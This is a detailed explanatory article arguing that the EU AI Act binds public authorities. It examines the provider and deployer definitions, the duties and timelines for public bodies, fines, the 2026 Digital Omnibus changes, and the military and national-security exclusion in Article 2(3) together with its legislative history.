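# Does the EU AI Act Exempt the Public Sector?

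## The claim and whom the Act binds

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. One claim is that the Act regulates companies but not governments.

The claim that the EU AI Act exempts the public sector is false. The Act's definitions of the parties it binds name public authorities, and at least one duty, a written assessment of how a system may affect people's rights, falls mainly on public bodies. The Act also has gaps. It does not apply to AI systems in so far as someone markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it gives police and migration authorities special treatment in several places. People disagree about how much of the state these gaps leave out, but both sides assume that the Act binds governments.

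### What the Act regulates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft of the Act in April 2021. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the adopted Act as "product safety legislation at heart" in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* (2025). The Act treats AI systems as products that someone has to make safe, with stricter requirements for riskier systems.

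The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out four tiers of risk. The top tier is practices that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). The second is high-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements because of their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk purposes, many of which are things that mostly states do: granting public benefits, policing, controlling borders and administering justice. A lighter tier covers chatbots, deepfakes and the like, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places no new obligations on the remaining systems, which were estimated at 85% of all AI systems when the Act was proposed.

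In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules, including those for Annex III uses, which now apply from December 2027. Some duties of public bodies are therefore already law but do not yet apply. The amendment did not change the provisions that determine whether the claim is true.

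### Providers, deployers and public authorities

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. When a city hospital buys diagnostic software, the software firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

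In the European Commission's *Article 3*, both definitions (Article 3(3) and 3(4)) cover natural and legal persons and any "public authority, agency or other body". The *Article 3* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, shows no change to either definition. The only exception in the definition of a deployer is for personal, non-professional use, which no ministry can plausibly claim.

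An authority that buys its software is therefore a deployer. An authority that builds its own can also be a provider. A welfare office that writes a tool for its own caseworkers does not place it on the market, because that requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". But a provider can also be someone who puts a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines, without any commercial condition, as supplying a system for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

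Suppose a city hires a contractor to develop a system that assesses housing benefit claims, and starts using it under the city's name. The city is the provider because it had the system developed and put it into service for its own use. It is also the deployer because it uses the system, so it has both sets of duties. For a high-risk system, the provider's duties are much heavier, since they include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before first use. If the city had bought a finished product sold under the vendor's name, the vendor would have been responsible for those tasks.

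A public body might dispute that it is the provider of an unbranded in-house tool, because the definition of a provider also requires the system to go into service under the body's "own name or trademark". A city's lawyer might say that a nameless script on an office server has neither. That reading looks weak because it would give the words "for own use" very little effect.

Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, does not distinguish between public and private bodies. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it applies the Act to providers that market systems or put them into service in the Union, wherever they are based, and to deployers established or located in the Union. It also covers importers, distributors and certain manufacturers. The European Commission says the framework applies to "both public and private actors" inside and outside the EU.

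The Act also covers the EU's own institutions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 23*, it "should also apply to Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" when they act as providers or deployers. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, do not bind by themselves, but Article 3(48), an operative provision, supports the same reading. It puts the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's internal privacy watchdog, in the place of the national supervisor for AI systems that EU institutions use, a role that would have no purpose if those institutions were exempt.

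The history of the ban on social scoring also counts against the claim. The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited the practice only when it was done by public authorities or on their behalf. The final Act dropped that restriction, and the Commission now lists the ban as covering social scoring "for public and private purposes".

### The exemption for foreign authorities

Article 2 contains several exemptions, including those for scientific research, testing before release and most open-source software. Nearly all depend on what a system is for or how it is used, and public bodies and companies can rely on them equally. This is true even of the security exclusion, which applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Only Article 2(4) exempts authorities because they are public, and it concerns foreign authorities.

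The exemption for foreign authorities exists because the Act applies well beyond the EU. Under Article 2(1)(c), it covers a provider or deployer outside the EU if the output of its system is used in the Union. Without an exemption, an American police force that ran a face search and sent the match to investigators in Lyon could be a deployer under EU law. According to Recital 22, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemption accounts for existing arrangements with foreign partners with whom information and evidence are exchanged, and for the special needs of future cooperation with them.

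The conditions for exemption under Article 2(4) are fairly tight. The body must be an international organisation or a public authority of a third country (one outside the EU). It must be using the AI system within international cooperation or agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state. It must also provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. A foreign education ministry whose system graded diplomas for European universities would not qualify. The investigators in Lyon would not qualify either, because they are not a foreign authority. They are responsible for their own use of AI under the ordinary rules.

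### Three positions

Arguments about the Act and the state tend to run together three positions that differ a good deal.

The claim is that the Act exempts governments. Dated statements of it by a named person are scarce, and there is no good evidence of how many people believe it. The nearest is a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in a podcast interview of 16 June 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post. Hinton noted that the European regulations have a clause excluding military uses of AI, and concluded that governments will put rules on firms and individuals but are "not willing to regulate themselves". He was roughly right about the clause, but his conclusion is far broader than a military exclusion supports. He had made a narrower point at a conference in Toronto a year earlier. Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run 'lots of safety experiments'* (2024) reports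 him as saying only that the European legislation does not apply to military applications, and that defence departments would not let governments rule out lethal autonomous weapons. Hinton may have meant no more than this in 2025, but his later remark, read alone, amounts to the claim that governments are exempt.

Civil-society critics argue that the Act formally binds governments but exempts their most intrusive uses of AI. In a September 2023 open letter on the drafts, published by Amnesty International (2023), the signatories objected to a loophole that would let "companies and public authorities alike" decide that their own systems were not subject to the high-risk requirements. That objection makes sense only if the requirements apply to public authorities. Once the text was final, the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law, a group of civil-society lawyers, called its rules "riddled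 with far-reaching exceptions", above all for law enforcement and migration, as Greenberg reports in *EU AI Act "Riddled" with Loopholes*. The Green MEP Alexandra Geese, who had worked for a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance, told Computer Weekly that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had weakened the list of bans in the final stages. According to Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation*, no restrictions remain on surveillance in public spaces once a state deems it necessary for national security. The critics' underlying point is that the exceptions are concentrated where the state has most power over people, so counting the public bodies the Act covers misses the main problem.

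The third position is that the Act binds governments, with limited exceptions. This is the Commission's view and the plain sense of the text. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) agrees. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the Act as applying to "all public and commercial actors", apart from exceptions such as research and exclusively military systems. The French law professor Marion Ho-Dac also takes this view in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (2024), writing that the Act requires organisations "privées comme publiques" (both private and public) to comply.

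The critics and the Commission mostly agree on what the articles provide, but they disagree about how much the exceptions allow. The Commission calls the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by police "narrow". Even if a critic is right about how much the exceptions allow, that does not show that governments are exempt.

### Where the claim comes from

No one seems to have studied how people arrive at the claim, so its origins can only be inferred. One likely origin is the shortening of the Act's exemptions in summaries. The word "exclusively" limits the security exclusion, but it is easily dropped. Hinton's version omits it, as does the law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *EU AI Act*, which shortens the list of exemptions to areas such as "military/defence, R&D and third country public authority use". A reader could conclude that anything a defence ministry does is out of scope,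 including its use of payroll software.

The worst example is INNOQ's *Article 2*, a page in an online browser for the Act, which presents as "Legal Text" a passage that differs from the enacted article. The enacted paragraph 3 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. INNOQ's version exempts "the military, defence, or national security activities of a Member State". It drops "exclusively" and exempts a state's activities rather than systems with a certain purpose, which reads far more like a privilege of governments. The enacted paragraph 4 deals with foreign authorities, while INNOQ's brings in the EU institutions, which the enacted text leaves to a recital. The page therefore makes the Act look looser on national governments and stricter on the EU institutions than it is.

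Article 2(4) could contribute to the claim in a similar way, because without the words "in a third country" it would exempt public authorities in general. The law firms' summaries, including Slaughter and May's and Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*, keep that qualifier. Summaries tend instead to omit the exemption's conditions. Browne Jacobson's *Step 2* (2024), a checklist of exemptions, leaves out the requirement of adequate safeguards, and its wording would cover "international cooperation" of any kind.

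Headlines probably spread the claim more than law-firm guides do, since more people read them. Euronews published the opinion piece *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI* (2023) while negotiators were still arguing over the text. In January 2025 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) headed an item with the allegation that lobbying had given police and border authorities "surveillance freedoms". Both headlines express the critics' position, but someone who reads nothing further can easily conclude that the Act exempts the public sector. Some articles also move from the critics' position to the broader claim. After setting out the lawyers' objections, Greenberg concludes that governments and law enforcement "can largely exempt themselves", and The Good Lobby's *State lobbyists roll back AI Act* refers to "broad exemptions for public authorities".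 A policy paper from the Indian think tank ORF (2025) correctly describes the Act as covering the public and private sectors, but then lists law enforcement with national security among the domains that "remain exempt under specific conditions". Law enforcement is in fact one of the Annex III areas, where the high-risk requirements apply.

The Act may also mislead people because it uses the language of commerce, such as products, importers, distributors and CE marks (the conformity label on European goods). Early drafts also placed few duties on deployers, those who merely use a system. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional law, the drafts "left deployers almost fully unregulated". Public bodies often buy their AI rather than build it, so anyone who learned about the Act from those drafts had some reason to think it would hardly affect public bodies. The final text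 gave deployers more duties.

Article 2 determines who owes duties under the Act, and turnover is not one of its criteria. A ministry is therefore not exempt merely because it has no turnover, though that is a natural inference from the Act's best-known figure, the maximum fine. Smuha gives that fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

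## What public bodies must do, by when, and under what penalty

Public bodies have nearly all the duties that companies have under the Act, plus several that most companies do not. As of December 2026, only the lighter duties apply. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and rules on AI literacy and transparency are also in force. The duties for Annex III systems, which matter most to welfare offices, schools and courts, start on 2 December 2027.

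| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding prohibited practices (Article 5) | Everyone the Act covers | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans added in 2026 |
| Supporting AI literacy (Article 4) | All providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers of chatbots, generative AI and some biometric systems | 2 August 2026 |
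| Careful use of high-risk systems (Article 26) | All deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Registering use, and not using unregistered systems (Articles 26(8) and 49) | Public authorities and EU institutions | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, some lenders and insurers | 2 December 2027 |
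| Explaining decisions (Article 86) | Deployers of Annex III systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk dates in the table apply to Annex III systems. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

### Duties that already apply

The Article 5 bans most likely to affect a town hall or a school are those on social scoring and emotion recognition. The European Commission's list of bans includes emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a public university must not use software that infers from students' faces whether they are bored. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A deployer, such as a council, breaks the new bans only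 if it uses a system for that purpose, not if it has an image generator that someone could misuse.

Article 4, on AI literacy, used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about the AI they worked with. Since July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level in any individual. The recital explaining the change cites the burden on smaller enterprises. That reason has little to do with ministries, but the weaker duty applies to them too. A council must still do something to comply, and a decent short course for its caseworkers is probably enough.

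Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry's press office could easily fall under that last rule. Providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* notes that the extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties.

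### Duties for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties that apply to public and private deployers alike. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people.

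Under Article 26(8), public authorities and EU institutions must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the authority registers itself, selects the system and registers its use, and that other deployers may do so voluntarily. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and those for policing and migration go into a non-public part of the database. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority must inform the provider or distributor and may not use the system, a ban that does not apply to private companies.

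The fundamental rights impact assessment also falls mainly on public bodies, and most companies don't have to do one. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, bodies governed by public law and private entities providing public services must carry out the assessment before they first use an Annex III system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* links these private entities to tasks in education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, so a private hospital group may need an assessment too. The only other deployers that must do one are those using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

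The assessment covers six things: the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups of people the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they risk, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. The deployer has to update the assessment when any of this changes. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider.

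The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, but does not need the authority's permission to go ahead. A body that finds serious risks, describes them candidly and proceeds has met Article 27, though it may still breach other law. The deployer's entry in the database must include a summary of the findings, which the public can read except in the case of police and migration systems.

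The Omnibus did not change the assessment's six parts or who must carry it out. It changed how the assessment fits with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky processing of personal data. Previously, the assessment was to "complement" the privacy one. Deployers may now cross-refer to the privacy assessment or copy in the relevant parts, and the AI Office's template must allow for this. This saves some duplicated work, but it also makes it easier for an authority to reuse a data protection document to address whether a system discriminates.

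Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when they are subject to a decision that relied on the output of an Annex III system. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

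It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 and Article 49, the general rule on registration, are outside those sections, so formally both have applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The sensible reading is that neither has much effect before then, though a court could disagree.

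Campaigners dislike the delay more than any other part of the Omnibus. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls it "the most consequential change", and EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. The shortage of standards is a good reason to give providers more time, since they would otherwise have to build to requirements that nobody had spelled out. It is a weaker reason for letting a welfare office wait until December 2027 to tell applicants that AI helped decide their case.

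### Systems already in use

Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the new rules apply. The Act generally applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that introduced CV-screening software in 2026 could in principle run it unchanged for twenty years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Public authorities do not get that indefinite reprieve. The same paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to take the necessary steps to comply "in any case" by 2 August 2030. Public bodies therefore get a long delay but a stricter end point than companies. People arguing over whether this is favouritism tend to mention only the delay or only the end point.

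The Omnibus moved the cut-off date for older systems from 2 August 2026 to the date on which the high-risk rules apply, which for Annex III is 2 December 2027, but kept the 2030 deadline. Systems introduced in those additional sixteen months therefore also qualify for the delay, while the gap between the start of the rules and the deadline for public bodies has shrunk from four years to two years and eight months.

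Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the delay depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" went on the market or into service. If a vendor lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without additional obligations. A city that bought an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 would apparently also have until August 2030. Any significant change to the design ends the delay.

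Article 111 does not affect the bans in Article 5, so a social-scoring system has been unlawful since February 2025 even if it was already in use before then.

The EU's own large-scale IT systems, the shared databases that member states use for borders, visas and asylum, have a separate deadline. Their AI components must comply by 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027. This is the latest compliance date in Article 111, and most of the people recorded in these databases cannot vote in the EU.

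### Example: a welfare office's scoring tool

Suppose a city's welfare office builds its own tool to score applications for housing benefit. The city is then both provider and deployer, like the city in the earlier example that hired a contractor. The tool is high-risk under Annex III. Article 6(3) excludes some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and a tool that scores applicants almost certainly does.

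If the office launches in January 2028, every duty applies before the first real application goes through the tool. As provider, the city needs:

- a risk management system, suitable training data, technical documentation and automatic logs;
- a design that allows human oversight and is accurate, robust and secure;
- a quality management system, which can be proportionate to the size of the organisation;
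- a conformity assessment, and an entry for the tool in the EU database.

The city can carry out the conformity assessment itself, since among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. This is a weakness when the same city hall develops, uses and assesses the system.

As the deployer, the city must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment, notify the market surveillance authority of the results and register its use of the tool. It must train and appoint the caseworkers who oversee the scores, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Later it must keep the logs, watch for problems, suspend the tool if it presents a risk, and explain decisions to applicants who ask. If the tool turned out to mark down applicants from one neighbourhood, several of these duties would apply at once.

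If the same office had launched the same tool in October 2026, almost none of this would have applied on the first day. The office would have had to support its staff's AI literacy and avoid social scoring, which could include lowering people's scores for unrelated behaviour, such as unpaid library fines. If the tool included a chatbot for applicants, the transparency rules would have applied too. EU data protection law would have applied in full, including its own impact assessment and its limits on purely automated decisions.

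The 2026 tool would also have stayed outside the high-risk rules after December 2027, as long as nobody significantly changed its design. If the city rebuilt the scoring model in 2029, the provider's duties would apply in full from then on. Otherwise, the deadline would be 2 August 2030. An applicant in 2029 could therefore have fewer rights under the Act than an applicant in another city, only because the first city launched its tool earlier. Offices with half-finished tools also have a reason to rush them into service before 2 December 2027 and then avoid improving them.

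Testing a tool for ethnic bias usually requires data about ethnicity, which privacy law tightly restricts. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must strictly control access to the data and delete it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

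### Fines and other penalties

The claim that governments are exempt is strongest on penalties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, fines are capped at €35 million for prohibited practices, €15 million for breaches of a list of other duties, and €7.5 million for giving misleading information to the authorities. The higher ceilings based on turnover apply only to undertakings, meaning bodies engaged in economic activity, so only the fixed sums could matter for a typical ministry. But Article 99(8) leaves each member state to decide "to what extent" its public authorities may be fined, which seems to let a state rule out such fines entirely and, on this argument, exempt itself.

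The list of duties that carry the €15 million ceiling slightly strengthens the argument, because it includes Article 26, and with it the public deployer's duty to register, as well as Article 50, but omits Article 27. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, the most important duty that falls mainly on public bodies, so there is no fine set at EU level for failing to carry one out. Member states can still penalise that failure, because Article 99(1), as amended, requires them to set penalties for "any infringement" and includes administrative fines among the options.

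Article 83(7) of the General Data Protection Regulation contains a very similar clause, and states' use of it gives some idea of how they may use their discretion under the AI Act. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 2017 generally ruled out fines on public authorities. Spain's 2018 data protection law provided for reprimands instead of fines for most public bodies. Ireland's 2018 act allowed fines but capped them at €1 million for authorities that do not compete in a market. Each state must legislate afresh for the AI Act and may choose differently, but these earlier choices make it likely that some authorities will face no fines.

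Public bodies would still be subject to the Act even if they could not be fined. Article 99(8) concerns only administrative fines. Article 99(1) separately requires every state to lay down penalties for infringements by operators, a term that includes public deployers, and those penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A state that exempts its ministries from fines must still provide other penalties, such as warnings or non-monetary measures.

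Even without fines, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, carry out inspections and order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. If a welfare office has reorganised its work around a scoring tool, losing the tool could hurt it more than a fine, which would only move money from one public budget to another. Anyone who thinks a public body has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation, though since the Omnibus, requests under the Act go through the market surveillance authority. The Act applies directly in every member state, so someone refused a benefit can cite a breach when challenging the refusal in court, regardless of the national rule on fines.

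How well these powers work depends on the bodies that hold them, and in many countries a ministry's supervisor will be another part of the same government. Some supervisors have also been designated late. The German government acknowledged in its bill to the Bundestag that member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany's law designating them, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026, almost a year later.

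The EU made its own institutions subject to fines. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*, the European Data Protection Supervisor has been able to impose them since 2 August 2025, up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches. Those ceilings are about a twentieth of the fixed sums in Article 99, and the Supervisor must take the institution's annual budget into account. Even so, they show that the legislators had no objection in principle to fining a public body.

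No supervisor can yet penalise a public body for breaching the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, because those duties do not apply until December 2027. Each year, member states must tell the Commission what fines they have issued, and the European Data Protection Supervisor must do the same for its fines on EU institutions. Those reports should eventually show how often public bodies are fined.

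## The exclusion for military, defence and national security

None of the duties or penalties described so far apply to an AI system while someone uses it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion, in Article 2(3), is the widest gap in the Act's coverage of the state, and the Digital Omnibus on AI left it unchanged.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

The first of the paragraph's three subparagraphs, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law". This mostly restates an existing limit, since an EU regulation cannot go beyond the EU's powers. The subparagraph also preserves member states' competences concerning national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work, but it does not name any systems that fall outside the Act.

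The second subparagraph has more practical effect. It excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. "In so far" means that the same software can be excluded when one office uses it and covered when another does. The word "exclusively", which summaries tend to drop, means that a partly military purpose is not enough for the exclusion to apply.

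The Act normally covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the Union, but the third subparagraph makes an exception if that output is used only for the three excluded purposes. A Canadian firm could run its own model on satellite images in Ottawa and send a list of suspicious ships to the Portuguese navy without coming under the Act. If the navy passed the list to fisheries inspectors, the use would no longer be exclusively military, and the Act could apply.

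The exclusion depends on what an AI system is used for, not who uses it, so a private contractor that uses AI to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence service falls outside the Act. A defence ministry that uses CV-screening software to hire civilian cleaners probably falls inside it, because recruitment is an Annex III use and hiring cleaners is hard to describe as a defence purpose. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the same interpretation and place Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, within the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation.

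### Systems with several purposes

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act covers systems that serve more than one purpose or change purpose later. In the table, "security" stands for all three excluded purposes.

| Purpose for which the provider supplied the system | Later use | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Security only | Security | No |
| Security only | Something else, even temporarily | Yes, to the other use; whoever makes that use must ensure that the system complies |
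| Security and something else | Security | Yes, to the provider, but not to the security use |
| Civilian or police work | Security | Not to the security use |

A company that sells face recognition to both police and intelligence services must therefore build it to the Act's requirements, though the intelligence services don't have to follow the rules for deployers. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects this to limit the exclusion in practice, because security agencies often depend on commercial developers, and a separate product for them may not be profitable. This is plausible for agencies that buy off-the-shelf software, but less so for a large agency that can pay for its own.

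### Example: an intelligence service's image-analysis system

Suppose an intelligence service commissions a system that matches faces in video footage against its files, and uses it only to track a group planning to attack the national parliament. The Act does not apply to the service or to the company that built the system. The service needs no fundamental rights impact assessment and no entry in the EU database. The Article 5 bans do not bind it either, so it could run the system live on street cameras. The Commission's guidelines give nearly the same example, in which an agency, or a private operator working for one, uses real-time remote biometric identification to gather intelligence.

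The service then lends the system to a city's police for a month to look for burglars in recorded footage. Burglary is ordinary crime, so the Act applies to the police's use from the first search. The police are now a deployer and, on the Commission's reading, must verify that the system complies before they start using it. It very likely doesn't, because its developer had no reason to write the technical documentation or carry out a conformity assessment. The police might also take on the provider's duties, since Article 25 transfers those to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The intelligence service's own use stays outside the Act.

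If the loan took place before December 2027, the high-risk duties would not yet apply, and the Article 5 bans would be the Act's main constraint on the police.

The answer is less clear if the police borrow the system to investigate a suspected terrorist, because terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, reads the Act as not applying when police use AI for national-security purposes. The Commission says the Act covers any use for preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, including to prevent threats to public security. The word "exclusively" favours the Commission's reading, because a police force building a criminal case has at least one purpose that the Act does not exclude.

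### How the clause grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, added national security to the exclusion that November. Its compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), based the change on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

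The Council's common position of December 2022 kept the addition and extended the exclusion to defence. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, "a number of Member States" wanted this. The best account of which ones is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 France's representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position at a later meeting. The French government did not respond to the journalists' requests for comment before publication.

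Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and kept the Commission's military-only wording. Two weeks before the last round of talks, the Spanish presidency warned governments that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's version. In its note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency suggested splitting the clause into one part protecting states' competences over public and national security and another excluding military and defence activities.

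The deal announced on 9 December 2023 looked much like that split. Eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* summarises it as excluding systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and mentions national security only as a competence that the Act should not affect. The enacted second subparagraph also excludes systems used for national security. Either the announcement was abbreviated or the exclusion was widened again during the final drafting. The second is possible, because the journalist Luca Bertuzzi told Hendrix (2023) the same day, in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some articles did not yet have an agreed text. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

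### What counts as national security

Recital 24 justifies the national-security part of the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) and the operational needs of security work. For military and defence uses, it adds that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. Critics mostly attack the national-security part, but the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* also asked whether an army using face recognition on a humanitarian mission has a "military purpose", a term the final Act does not define.

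The same paper, which seven other groups endorsed, argued that the Act does not regulate security policy, because its requirements mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure, which intelligence services need as much as anyone else. This is a good argument about the technical requirements, but it is weaker for the rest of the Act, because a ban on live face recognition or a duty to report to a supervisor does constrain how a service operates.

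Critics mainly worry that governments will stretch the term "national security". Vogiatzoglou points to the lack of a common definition among member states, and reports fears that governments will invoke national security in areas such as border management. The Court of Justice, however, defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, "such as terrorist activities". The Commission repeats this definition in its guidelines. The Court has held that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not qualify.

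Public security, which the Act does cover, is hard to distinguish from national security because EU law describes both in terms of serious threats to the fundamental interests of society. The Court separates them by the nature, gravity and specific circumstances of the threat, and treats the general, permanent risk of unrest or serious crime as a matter of public security. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this test when a product goes on sale, because a threat may become more or less acute afterwards. Intelligence services and police also increasingly work together, which makes their purposes harder to separate.

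On this test, routine border control should fall under the Act. Annex III lists migration and border control among the high-risk areas, which would make little sense if managing a border were a national-security purpose in itself. A state would have a better case for exempting a system used only to find members of a known terrorist group at one crossing.

Some evidence suggests that governments overuse the national-security label. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes BOSCO, a Spanish system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. In 2018 the campaign group Civio asked for its source code, and the government refused on national-security grounds. An electricity subsidy has little to do with national security, but it took seven years to get the refusal overturned, when Spain's Supreme Court rejected the government's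 argument in 2025. However, the case was about access to information, and the system predates the Act. None of the paper's examples shows a government relying on Article 2(3) itself. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since governments often classify such projects.

### The Court of Justice rulings

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two cases about telephone and internet data. *Privacy International* concerned British rules under which security agencies obtained communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies retain such data. Governments argued that EU law did not apply to these measures because they served national security.

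The Court disagreed. It held that states define their own essential security interests, but that no measure is exempt from EU law merely because it protects national security. The Court distinguished what a state does itself from what it requires of private companies. EU rules on privacy in electronic communications apply when the state orders a phone company to store or hand over data, but not when an intelligence service intercepts messages with its own equipment.

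The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies regardless of who carries out the activity. Vogiatzoglou therefore argues that it contradicts *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court of Justice reserved the national-security exception for purely governmental activity. On this view, the Court could narrow the exclusion because its case law interprets the EU treaties, which rank above a regulation. Member states had already tried to insert an almost identically worded exclusion into a draft ePrivacy Regulation in 2021.

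The conflict is less certain than this suggests, and Vogiatzoglou qualifies it with "arguably". In 2020 the Court was interpreting an existing directive on electronic communications. It did not hold that every EU law must cover companies that work for intelligence services, and legislators can normally give a new law a narrower scope. The rulings do more to weaken the stated justification, because if Article 4(2) does not remove private companies from EU law, it cannot by itself explain why the AI Act leaves them out.

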